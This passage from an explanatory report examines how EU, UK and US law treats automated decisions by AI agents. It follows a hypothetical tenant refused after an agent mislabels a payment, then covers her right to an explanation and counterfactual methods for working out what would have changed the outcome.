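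The analogy is also weaker if the landlord runs the whole agent himself. The Court's ruling concerned a score sent to a third party, whereas here the landlord is responsible for both the label and the refusal, so Mara can ask him about both. But the employee who signs the refusal may know as little about the label as a bank knows about a credit score. SCHUFA does not settle whether one part of an organisation can "draw strongly" on another part's automated output.

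The database entry at step 8 fits the judgment better, since other landlords receive it. If they rely heavily on it, making the entry could count as an automated decision, even though whoever made it knew nothing about the flats Mara would apply for next. She would have to prove that reliance, and a high refusal rate would not be enough. If 20 people apply for each flat, landlords refuse 95% of applicants whatever the database contains. She would need to compare similar applicants with and without an entry. If landlords accept one in 20 without an entry and one in 200 with one, they probably rely heavily on it.

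### Uber's suspended drivers

A provisional step can also be a decision in its own right if it harms someone immediately. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls the fine the second-largest GDPR penalty yet.

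The case began in France in 2020, when the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

The authority examined events between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. Sterling cites as examples drivers who, according to the software, had taken detours to inflate fares or accepted trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation or, if they persisted, a permanent one. The authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions, and that the decisions affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked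 account cannot earn money through the platform.

According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber broke the prohibition in Article 22 and told drivers too little about automated decisions, contrary to Article 13. The Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adds that Uber has ended both violations.

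Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes part of the findings. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings.

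Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year of the period and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by it, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, would be misleading. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover in 2025. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

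The finding on temporary suspensions matters most for agents. A suspended driver loses income even if the company presents the suspension as a precaution until someone looks at the case. If the courts uphold the Dutch authority's reasoning, an agent that freezes a benefit payment pending review may already have taken an automated decision, even if a caseworker later restores the payment. Mara's label is different because it had no effect on her until the agent acted on it.

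### How much human involvement is enough?

Since the Dutch authority found no human involvement in the suspensions, its findings don't show how much would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered that question in April 2023, when it ruled on drivers' claims against Uber and its rival Ola. Uber said that members of its risk team had examined signs of fraud before it permanently deactivated the drivers' accounts, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than a purely symbolic act.

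EU data protection authorities take a similar position in guidelines they revised in 2018. They say the human involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Suppose the landlord's employee reads the agent's summary of Mara's application, which gives Mara's confirmed income as €2,000. The employee checks that this is below €2,500 and signs the refusal. She is free to overrule the agent and has thought about the case, so her part is more than symbolic. But she has not seen the bank statement, and nothing in the summary would make her ask for it. Under the guidelines, the refusal would probably still count as solely automated. A court might instead decide that relying on a colleague's or a system's summary is ordinary office work, and that the employee made the decision.

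Allianz's employees in Australia also decide claims from an agent's summary. Their work falls outside the GDPR, but a European insurer with the same arrangement would have to ask whether the agent's action counts as an automated decision. The answer would depend on what the employee can open besides the summary and how often she opens it.

### The UK, Colorado and California

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

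The EU prohibits significant automated decisions except on the three grounds above. The main change in the UK is that a restriction of this kind now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin. A British landlord could therefore let an agent refuse someone like Mara without getting her consent or showing that automation was necessary for a contract. He would still have to tell her about the decision and let her contest it. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU.

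Colorado's SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, more broadly covers technology that deployers use to "materially influence" a decision, so human involvement alone does not exempt a decision. The agent's work on Mara's file would very likely qualify, because her income would have been above the threshold without the wrong label.

California's rules on automated decision technology apply from the same date but are closer to the European approach. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they list housing among the significant decisions. Technology substantially replaces a human if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the result. An employee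 who reads only a summary would probably fail the review requirement. The rules bind only businesses above certain size thresholds, so they would not normally apply to someone who lets a single flat.

The following table shows how the four laws apply when an agent prepares a refusal for an employee to sign, assuming that the decision is serious enough to fall under each law and that each law covers the deployer.

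| Law | Employee signs without checking | Employee reads only the agent's summary | Employee checks the evidence and can overrule the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered, unless an earlier output counts as a decision under SCHUFA |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Very likely covered | Very likely covered | Covered if the file still materially influences the decision |
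| California: automated decision technology rules | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |

In the EU, the UK and California, a deployer can therefore avoid the rules by having an employee check the evidence properly, which gives it a reason to pay for a real check. But a careful employee can still make a mistake, and the affected person then has no special right to contest the decision. Colorado's test avoids this problem, but it may also cover much simpler tools, such as a spreadsheet that ranks applicants, depending on how regulators and courts read "materially".

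### The dispute over changing Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital laws. The article currently opens with a person's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The new version would keep the three permitted grounds for these decisions but open by describing when deployers may make them. It would also let a deployer treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

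Mara's landlord could easily read 20 applications himself, which currently weakens any claim that he needs an agent to refuse people but would no longer count against him under the proposal. Supporters can argue that a human could make almost any decision given enough time and money, so the contract ground would rarely apply if "necessary" were read strictly. The proposal would also make it clearer to a lender that handles thousands of online applications whether it may automate its decisions.

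EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This fairly describes the change in emphasis, but Mara would have lost less than it suggests, because the Commission left in place her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. She would no longer have been able to argue that the landlord should not have let an agent refuse her on its own.

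Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that businesses were receptive to the Commission's deregulation agenda as a whole, while trade unions, consumer organisations and many civil society groups opposed it. When the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, began to retreat from the changes to the GDPR, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv called this a step in completely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*.

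The Council moved away from the Article 22 amendment early. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the amendment's apparent removal from the governments' first compromise text. A later draft still contained an explanatory recital on the subject, which restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. In June the Cypriot presidency listed the GDPR changes in its latest text in a note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The list is long but includes nothing on Article 22, and the presidency argues in the note that simplification should not lead to substantive changes to the GDPR's core principles.

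The governments agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary, describes changes on AI training, pseudonymised data, cookies and the reporting of data breaches. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes much the same changes. Neither account mentions a change to Article 22, so the Council appears to have kept the Commission's amendment out of its mandate.

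The Council, the Parliament and the Commission cannot begin negotiations until the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. In early October, Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in the Parliament as still far apart. Automated decisions may not be the hardest point to agree on, since a joint draft from two of the Parliament's committees in June largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decision-making, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The present Article 22 applies until the three institutions agree on a new text.

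Another part of the mandate could affect people like Mara even if Article 22 stays the same. KIberblick reports that companies would find it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for personal data. An affected person may need access to her data to find out that no human took part in the decision. Sterling describes how, in the Uber case, the Swiss group PersonalData.io helped French drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions affecting their work, which eventually led to the Dutch investigation. The group is now preparing a class action for compensation. Turki (2026), on the page *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

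### Who answers for the agent?

Uber ran the platform, held the drivers' data and deactivated the accounts, so the Dutch authority knew whom to fine. The decision to refuse Mara could involve four companies besides the landlord: the developer of the language model, the vendor that built the agent around it, her bank, and the operator of the tenant database. If the model mislabelled the payment, the landlord may say the mistake was not his.

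That would not release him from his duties under the GDPR. The law places most of them on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed. The landlord is a controller because he chose to screen tenants, set the €2,500 rule and deployed the agent. A vendor that runs the agent only on his instructions is a processor, with narrower duties. Mara can therefore contest the refusal with the landlord and leave him to take up the labelling error with the vendor.

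A vendor's role can change with what it does. If it also uses Mara's bank statement to improve its product for other customers, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. If it and the landlord jointly decide how to screen applicants, they may be joint controllers, and Mara can exercise her rights against either of them. If several companies are responsible for the same harmful processing, she can claim full compensation from one of them, which can then recover part of it from the others.

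Under SCHUFA, the vendor may itself have taken an automated decision if it supplies landlords with a finished verdict on each applicant and they draw strongly on it. Mara could then demand answers from the vendor, which knows how the label was produced. This reasoning is harder to apply to the model's developer, which supplied a general tool and will often know nothing about Mara or the landlord's rule. The developer may still be a processor if her data passes through its servers.

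The database operator has its own responsibilities because it decides to store and share refusals. If the landlord withdraws his refusal, he should tell the operator to correct the entry, but Mara can also ask the operator directly.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns in its 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations may struggle to work out who is a controller and who is a processor along the supply chain. It still regards organisations as responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their own systems.

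Agents make the allocation harder because they can choose their tools during a run. The GDPR requires a contract between a controller and each processor, and a processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another. Following either rule requires knowing in advance which companies will handle the data. If the agent decides halfway through a run to send Mara's bank statement to an online document reader, the company that runs the reader may have no contract with the landlord. He remains responsible for that transfer even if he never learns of it. He can reduce the risk by giving the agent a fixed list of services and blocking all others.

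## What explanation is the affected person owed?

Mara can contest her refusal with the landlord, but she first needs to know what went wrong. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets anyone subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This phrase could mean a general account of how the system works, or the reasons for one person's refusal. Companies have good reason to prefer the general account, which is easier to write and reveals less. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22, which arose from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

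### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency appealed and claimed trade secrecy. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that nobody could work out from this how the agency had reached her score.

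The ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to say what the agency must hand over. The expert asked for CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also asked for a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

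The information CK received showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her as uncreditworthy. This contradiction gave the Vienna judges a particular reason to want an explanation she could check. They asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can verify it, and what should happen when it contains trade secrets or other people's data.

### Neither the formula nor every step

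The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It reasoned that the right is meant to let a person put her side of the case and contest a decision, which she can't usefully do without understanding the reasons for it.

The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. However complex the process, the person must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed a similar counterfactual explanation eight years earlier, with the same law in mind.

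So CK's right to an explanation did not entitle her to the expert's list. To check whether her data are accurate, she can use another part of Article 15, the general right of access to one's own data, which also covers a profile the agency has generated about her. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the one the agency showed her, the agency has to explain the difference.

The judgment concerned a credit score, but its wording also matters for agents. It does not accept a detailed description of every step as an explanation, so a landlord who sends Mara the agent's full log has not explained the decision. The explanation must also cover what was "actually applied". A description of a scoring formula is accurate for everyone scored with it, but an agent's steps vary between applicants and between runs. The landlord would therefore have to look at Mara's run, because a web page about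 how the agent usually works would not cover what happened to her.

### Trade secrets, and what Austria did next

Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person sees. Austria had a statute that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. Even if the vendor's method for labelling payments is secret, as Mara's landlord might argue, the label on her own €700 reveals very little of it.

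PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) describes a separate dispute in which Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment three months later. A credit agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies scores in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good creditworthiness. The agency pleaded trade secrecy but never specified which information was secret, and did not submit it despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain the logic and the purposes for which it had used the data.

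Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), has spelled out what such an explanation must contain. In October 2023 a man applied for an energy contract and received, within a single minute, an email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him for poor credit. The authority concluded that no human could have handled the application in that time. It ordered both the credit agency and the energy supplier to tell him, within four weeks:

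- which specific data about him went into the score, and on what mathematical and statistical principles;
- how much each piece of data mattered and in which direction;
- what the score could mean for getting, keeping or losing a contract.

An average person must be able to understand the answer. The authority did not accept the supplier's answer, which only referred him to the agency's general information about its score. By the same reasoning, Mara's landlord could not fulfil his duty by sending her the vendor's brochure.

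The Austrian Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who is entitled to an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court ordered the credit agency to explain its logic because a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that order in June 2026. It held that the right depends on a specific automated decision that seriously affected the person, and that the lower court had never established that there was one.

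Mara's letter refusing her the flat is good evidence of a specific decision. It is harder for her to show that the entry in the tenant database led to one, because she would first have to identify a later refusal that relied on it, and that is the sort of thing she would be asking to find out.

### Article 86 and the American rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a second right to an explanation. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a human was involved, for example when an employee checked and signed a refusal. The article applies only where EU law doesn't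 already provide the same right, so it mainly covers decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

People should not count on the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act before December 2027, although its starting date is unclear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and the amending law that the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted in June did not change the wording of Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk apply from 2 December 2027. A claimant could argue that her right began in August because the list already exists. The deployer would answer that no listed system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The deployer has the better argument, because those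 rules also exempt some listed systems, such as ones that only perform a narrow procedural task. The Act also largely exempts systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

Annex III includes recruitment, public benefits and creditworthiness, but not private renting as such. Mara could use Article 86 only if checking a tenant's income counts as evaluating her creditworthiness. A job applicant or benefit claimant has a stronger claim to an explanation.

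For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary on the rule lets the lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how or why it counted against her.

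Regulation B also offers lenders sample reasons for denying credit, including "unable to verify income". Suppose Mara had applied for a loan and the same agent had made the same mistake. The lender would be tempted to give that reason, and Mara would probably call her client to ask why it had ignored the lender's letter, when the lender had never sent one. A lender's reasons must accurately describe what it considered, and this one would describe the case poorly because the agent never tried to verify her income.

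Colorado's SB 26-189 covers more than credit and will require deployers to give the person a plain-language account within 30 days of an adverse outcome. As under the American credit rules, the deployer must do this without being asked. Under Article 15 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act, the person has to ask. Someone who doesn't know that software was involved may never ask, although the GDPR also requires deployers to disclose automated decisions in their general privacy information.

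### Three letters to Mara

The landlord could write to Mara in several ways without telling a lie. The first letter names only the kinds of data the agent used:

> We assessed your application automatically using your application form, your bank statements and information from third parties. On this basis we cannot offer you the flat.

The second reproduces the log, of which this is a short extract:

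> Step 3, item 147 of 212: credit, €700.00, label INTERNAL_TRANSFER. Step 3, item 148 of 212: debit, €31.20, label GROCERIES. […] Step 4: confirmation requests sent, 1. Step 5: confirmed income, €2,000.00. Step 6: minimum €2,500.00, result FAIL.

The third names the payment that the agent left out:

> Our software refused your application because we require €2,500 of confirmed monthly income and could confirm only your salary of €2,000. We did not count the €700 you receive each month, or ask the payer to confirm it, because the software treated it as a transfer between your own accounts. If it is income, you can tell us who pays it, and an employee will then contact the payer and reconsider your application.

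The following table assumes that each law covers the decision. The column on American credit law also assumes that the application is for a loan.

| Letter | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 | US credit law | Colorado | Can Mara object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of data | Fails | Probably fails | Fails, as it gives no reason | Probably fails | Only in general terms |
| Full log | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails unless someone translates it | Yes, if she finds and understands item 147 |
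| Excluded payment | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes | Probably passes | Yes |

Companies do publish better documents than the first letter. Magenta's *Erklärung über die involvierte Logik in der Bonitätsprüfung bei T-Mobile Austria GmbH* (2026) explains how the Austrian phone company checks customers' credit. Although the exact calculation stays secret, the document discloses that the credit agency CRIF bases one of its scores on age, sex, name, address and payment history. Moving house can change this score, but income plays no part in it. Customers get a green, yellow or red result and can ask for a manual review even if the result is red.

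A customer could learn from a general notice that an old address in the company's records might have affected her score, but not whether it did, or whether an unpaid bill mattered far more. To find that out, she has to ask about her own case. If CRIF then claims that the calculation is secret, a regulator or court can demand to see it.

The log is more useful as evidence than as an explanation. It records one confirmation request, but a reader has to know that Mara has two payers to see that the agent should have sent another. Mara might well want to see the log anyway, for example to check whether the agent also mislabelled other payments. The label on the €700 is information about her, so she can very likely obtain it through the general right of access to her data. The Court of Justice kept that right separate from the right to an explanation, so she should request both the data and an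 explanation.

To write the third letter, the landlord has to decide which of the agent's many steps to mention. The agent probably left out other incoming payments too, such as €120 from Mara's sister and a €60 refund. A sensible rule is to mention any exclusion large enough to have changed the result. Mara was €500 short, so counting the sister's money and the refund, €180 in total, would not have changed the result, but counting the €700 alone would have. This rule keeps the letter short even when the run is long. It also fits the Court's suggestion that a deployer explain how different data would have changed the outcome.

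Even so, the landlord should not write that Mara would have got the flat if the software had labelled the payment correctly, because her client might not have confirmed it. He also has to find out why the agent left the payment out, and he can't assume that the agent's own account of its reasons is true.

### Do these rights help anyone?

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law grants people explanations that most of them lack the time, money and expertise to use. The Austrian cases support their point about time. More than five years after a final ruling in her favour, CK was still litigating over what the agency had to tell her. In the case before the Federal Administrative Court, about six and a half years passed between the complaint and the order to explain, which would be too late to help a rejected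 tenant get the flat.

The energy customer did better, even before the regulator ruled. He asked the credit agency for his data, received an inadequate answer, and wrote back that he would sue to correct anything false or incomplete. The agency treated this as a request for correction, checked his score by hand and improved it. The supplier also offered him a contract on different terms, but by then nearly three months had passed and he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. His case suggests that the right to ask can be useful even when the explanation is poor, because a specific request makes someone review the file. However, he was unusually persistent, and the digital rights organisation noyb represented him before the regulator.

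A harder objection is that the person can't tell whether the explanation is true. The Vienna judges feared that the right would be worthless if CK could not check the explanation, since a company could send her anything. CK's own experience gave them grounds for that fear. The Court of Justice chose an explanation she could understand over one she could verify, and left the rest for a regulator or court to examine. That was reasonable for CK, who could have done little with a formula and a year of other people's scores. But someone with the power to demand the records then has to check at least some explanations, or companies will have little to fear from sending false ones.

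The last objection concerns the technical methods that companies might use to write these explanations. Many of them divide up a score among the facts that produced it. Take the lender from the first section, which gives 0.001 points for each euro of monthly income, takes off 0.5 for each missed payment and approves at 2. Its applicant, with €2,200 and one missed payment, scored 1.7. Suppose that the average applicant earns €2,800 and has 0.4 missed payments, which gives an average score of 2.6. For a model this simple, a popular method called Shapley values multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the average:

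income: 0.001 × (2,200 − 2,800) = −0.6

missed payments: −0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.3

Together these account for the whole gap of 0.9 between her score and the average. Now suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender should have scored her at 2.2 and approved the loan, but the explanation comes out exactly the same, because the method takes the file as given. It describes how the model used the facts and is silent on whether they are true. Freiesleben and colleagues put the general point in their title, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*

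The reply is that the applicant can supply what the method lacks. She knows she has never missed a payment, so if the explanation shows that a missed payment counted against her, she knows what to dispute. This is a good reply when the error concerns a fact about her own life and the explanation mentions it. It is much weaker when the error is in the rule or in how the system treats other people, as Huang and Grote's point about the burden of proof implies. A rejected job applicant can correct her employment dates, but she can't tell from her own file that the system marks down everyone who took parental leave.

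The error in Mara's case does concern a fact about her own life, but applying Shapley values to the landlord's final rule would not reveal it. The rule has only one input, confirmed income, so the method would attribute the entire shortfall to that. A similar method applied to the model that labelled the payment might highlight the words in the bank statement that made it look like a transfer. The vendor's engineers could use this to prevent the same error with other tenants. Mara only needs to know that the agent left out her €700. To write the letter telling her so, the landlord has to compare her bank statement with the agent's total. If she named her client on the application form, he may notice the mistake before he sends the refusal.

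## Can one compute what would have changed the outcome?

The landlord can't tell Mara that she lost the flat because of the wrong label until he works out what would have happened with the right one. If a classifier had made the decision, he could change one number and run the formula again. But with the correct label, the agent would have written to a client it never contacted, and nobody knows what that client would have replied. Researchers have built methods for such questions, mostly to work out whether a patient would have done better under different treatment.

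### A run as a chain of states and actions

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each state that could come next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. In Mara's case, the state is everything the agent has on file about her, and the actions include labelling a payment and sending an email. The probabilities cover whether the payers reply. The reward is 1 if the agent accepts her and 0 if it refuses.

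These probabilities are enough for a forecast. If employers confirm income 90% of the time and freelance clients 80% of the time, independently, an applicant who needs both confirmations gets them with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But Mara is asking about a run that has already happened, and the forecast doesn't use any information from that run.

A structural causal model can use that information. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe each variable as a fixed function of its causes and a separate chance term *U*:

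next state = *g*(state, action, *U*)

All the randomness is in *U*. For the employer's reply, *U* might stand for whether the payroll clerk was at work that week, which the agent's choices do not affect. Counterfactual reasoning then takes three moves:

1. Infer from the observed run which chance events occurred.
2. Change an action.
3. Recompute everything that follows, holding those chance events fixed.

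### Mara's chances with the right label

The employer replied, so the chance events on that side were favourable. The run contains no information about the client, because the agent never wrote to it, so the client's chance of confirming stays at 0.8. Now change the label at step 3 from "transfer" to "income". At step 4 the agent sends two emails. The one to the employer is the same as before and gets the same reply. If the client also confirms, the total is €2,700 and the agent accepts her:

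P(accepted) = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

A plain replay from step 3 with the right label would send both emails again and give a 0.72 chance of approval. A complete rerun would also leave the label to chance. In the landlord's simulated test, the agent approved Mara in 7 of 20 runs. If it labels the payment correctly 35% of the time, the chance of approval in a complete rerun is 0.35 × 0.72, or about 0.25.

The 0.25 is Mara's chance if she submits the same file to the same agent again. The 0.72 is a forecast for a new applicant like her whose payments the agent labels correctly. Mara wants to know whether she would have got this flat with the correct label, and the probability of that is 0.8. It is higher than 0.72 because the forecast allows for the employer not replying, and Mara's employer did reply.

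The 0.8 is the rate for clients in general, so Mara's own figure should be higher if this client has confirmed her income to three earlier landlords. The calculation also assumes that the two replies are independent. Suppose instead that the landlord's mail server is down in 10% of runs and no reply arrives. When it works, employers always confirm and clients confirm in eight cases out of nine, which gives the same overall rates of 0.9 and 0.8. The employer's reply then proves that the server was working, so Mara's chance rises to 8/9, or about 0.89. The landlord could check for such a link by measuring how often clients confirm in other applicants' runs where the employer confirmed.

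### If the agent had written a bad email

Mara's case is easy in one respect because the agent never sent the email. The client had nothing to reply to, so its silence is not evidence of what it would have done. The problem is harder if the agent acted, but did so badly.

Suppose the agent had labelled the payment correctly and sent the client a curt email, which the client did not answer. About 50% of clients answer curt emails like this one, and 80% answer clearer ones. This client is among the half who ignore curt emails, and the two response rates are not enough to determine how that half would respond to a clearer email.

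If we assume, plausibly, that the clearer email gains some clients and loses none, then out of every 100 clients, 50 would answer either email, 30 only the clear one, and 20 neither. Mara's client is among the 50 who would not answer the less clear email, so the chance that the clear one would have worked is 30/50, or 0.6.

Oberst and Sontag extended this idea to any number of possible outcomes with their Gumbel-Max model:

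next state = the *s′* with the largest value of log P(*s′* | state, action) + *U*ₛ′

Each possible next state has its own chance term, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The state with the highest sum of log probability and chance term is selected, and the Gumbel distribution ensures that each state is selected with exactly its assigned probability. To estimate what would have happened under a different action, one draws many sets of chance terms, keeps those that would have produced the observed state, switches to the probabilities under the different action, and counts how often each state is selected.

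The model satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome *i* occurred, and the changed action moves the probabilities from *p* to *p′*. Another outcome *j* can replace *i* only if its probability grew by a larger factor:

*p′*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ > *p′*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

In the email example, the clear email multiplies the probability of a reply by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the probability of silence by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so a switch from silence to a reply is possible. With only two outcomes, the model puts the probability of that switch at 0.6, the same answer we get by assuming that everyone who would reply to the other email would also reply to the clear one.

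### Changing a few actions in a long sequence

So far, we have taken the changed action as given. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method for searching for the alternative to an observed sequence of *T* actions that would have led to the best result, while changing at most *k* of them. The limit keeps the alternative close to what happened and directs attention to a few decisions.

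Their algorithm first uses the Gumbel-Max model to compute counterfactual transition probabilities P*, which take into account the chance events of this particular run. It then works backwards from the last step. Let *h*(*s*, *r*, *c*) be the highest average reward obtainable in the last *r* steps, starting from state *s* with *c* changes still allowed. At each point the algorithm compares two options:

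keep the observed action *a*:  R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *h*(*s′*, *r* − 1, *c*)

switch to another action *b*:  R(*s*, *b*) + Σ P*(*s′* | *s*, *b*) · *h*(*s′*, *r* − 1, *c* − 1)

The sums run over all possible next states *s′*. The algorithm tries every alternative *b* and records the larger value. When no changes remain, it must keep the observed action. The best result for the whole run is *h*(*s*₀, *T*, *k*), where *s*₀ is the run's starting state. Because the altered run could still unfold in several ways by chance, the output is a policy, which gives the best action for each state the run might reach.

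The method's running time grows in proportion to *n*²*mTk*, where *n* is the number of states, *m* the number of actions, *T* the number of steps and *k* the number of changes. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested it on a simulated process with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. For three changes, the product is 20² × 10 × 20 × 3 = 240,000, which a computer can handle easily. The running time doubles with twice as many changes and quadruples with twice as many states.

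In 500 simulated runs, the best alternative always improved the average outcome, and the improvement grew with *k*. The method cannot do worse than the original run, since it can always repeat the observed actions. When the simulated process was more uncertain, the relative improvement was larger, but the number of different explanations rose quickly with *k*. A person trying to learn from the result might then have to read dozens of alternative histories.

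They also applied it to 73 patients who had received between 10 and 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were eleven themes a therapist could choose for a session. With three changes allowed, the expected outcome improved by more than 3% for only about a fifth of the patients, which suggests that most therapists had chosen themes close to the best available. For one patient, whose expected outcome improved by 9.5%, the algorithm repeatedly replaced sessions on changing thought patterns with sessions on becoming more active, starting when the patient began to get worse.

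A clinical psychology researcher from the original trial called this recommendation sensible. That makes it more plausible, but nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. The model also represents the patient's state by severity alone, so it leaves out things the patient said that may have led a therapist to avoid a theme. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the Gumbel-Max model and that they did not test the explanations with therapists.

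### When the states are continuous

*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extends the method to states such as blood pressure, which can take any value on a scale. The extension assumes that, for a given state and action, each value of the chance term leads to a different next state, so the exact value that occurred can be worked out from the observed next state.

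Suppose the model predicts an organ-failure score of 8 for a patient, with a typical spread of 2, and the patient scores 11. The chance term is (11 − 8)/2 = 1.5. If another treatment has a predicted score of 6 and the same spread, this patient would have scored 6 + 1.5 × 2 = 9. A new patient on that treatment would have an expected score of 6, but this patient's score is higher because the calculation applies the same bad luck to both treatments.

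The search is much harder when the possible states don't form a fixed list. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is then NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their algorithm explores the most promising action sequences first, and it still guarantees the best answer if small differences between states have limited effects. In tests with 12 steps and three changes, it took about as much computation as checking 7,400 of more than three million possible sequences.

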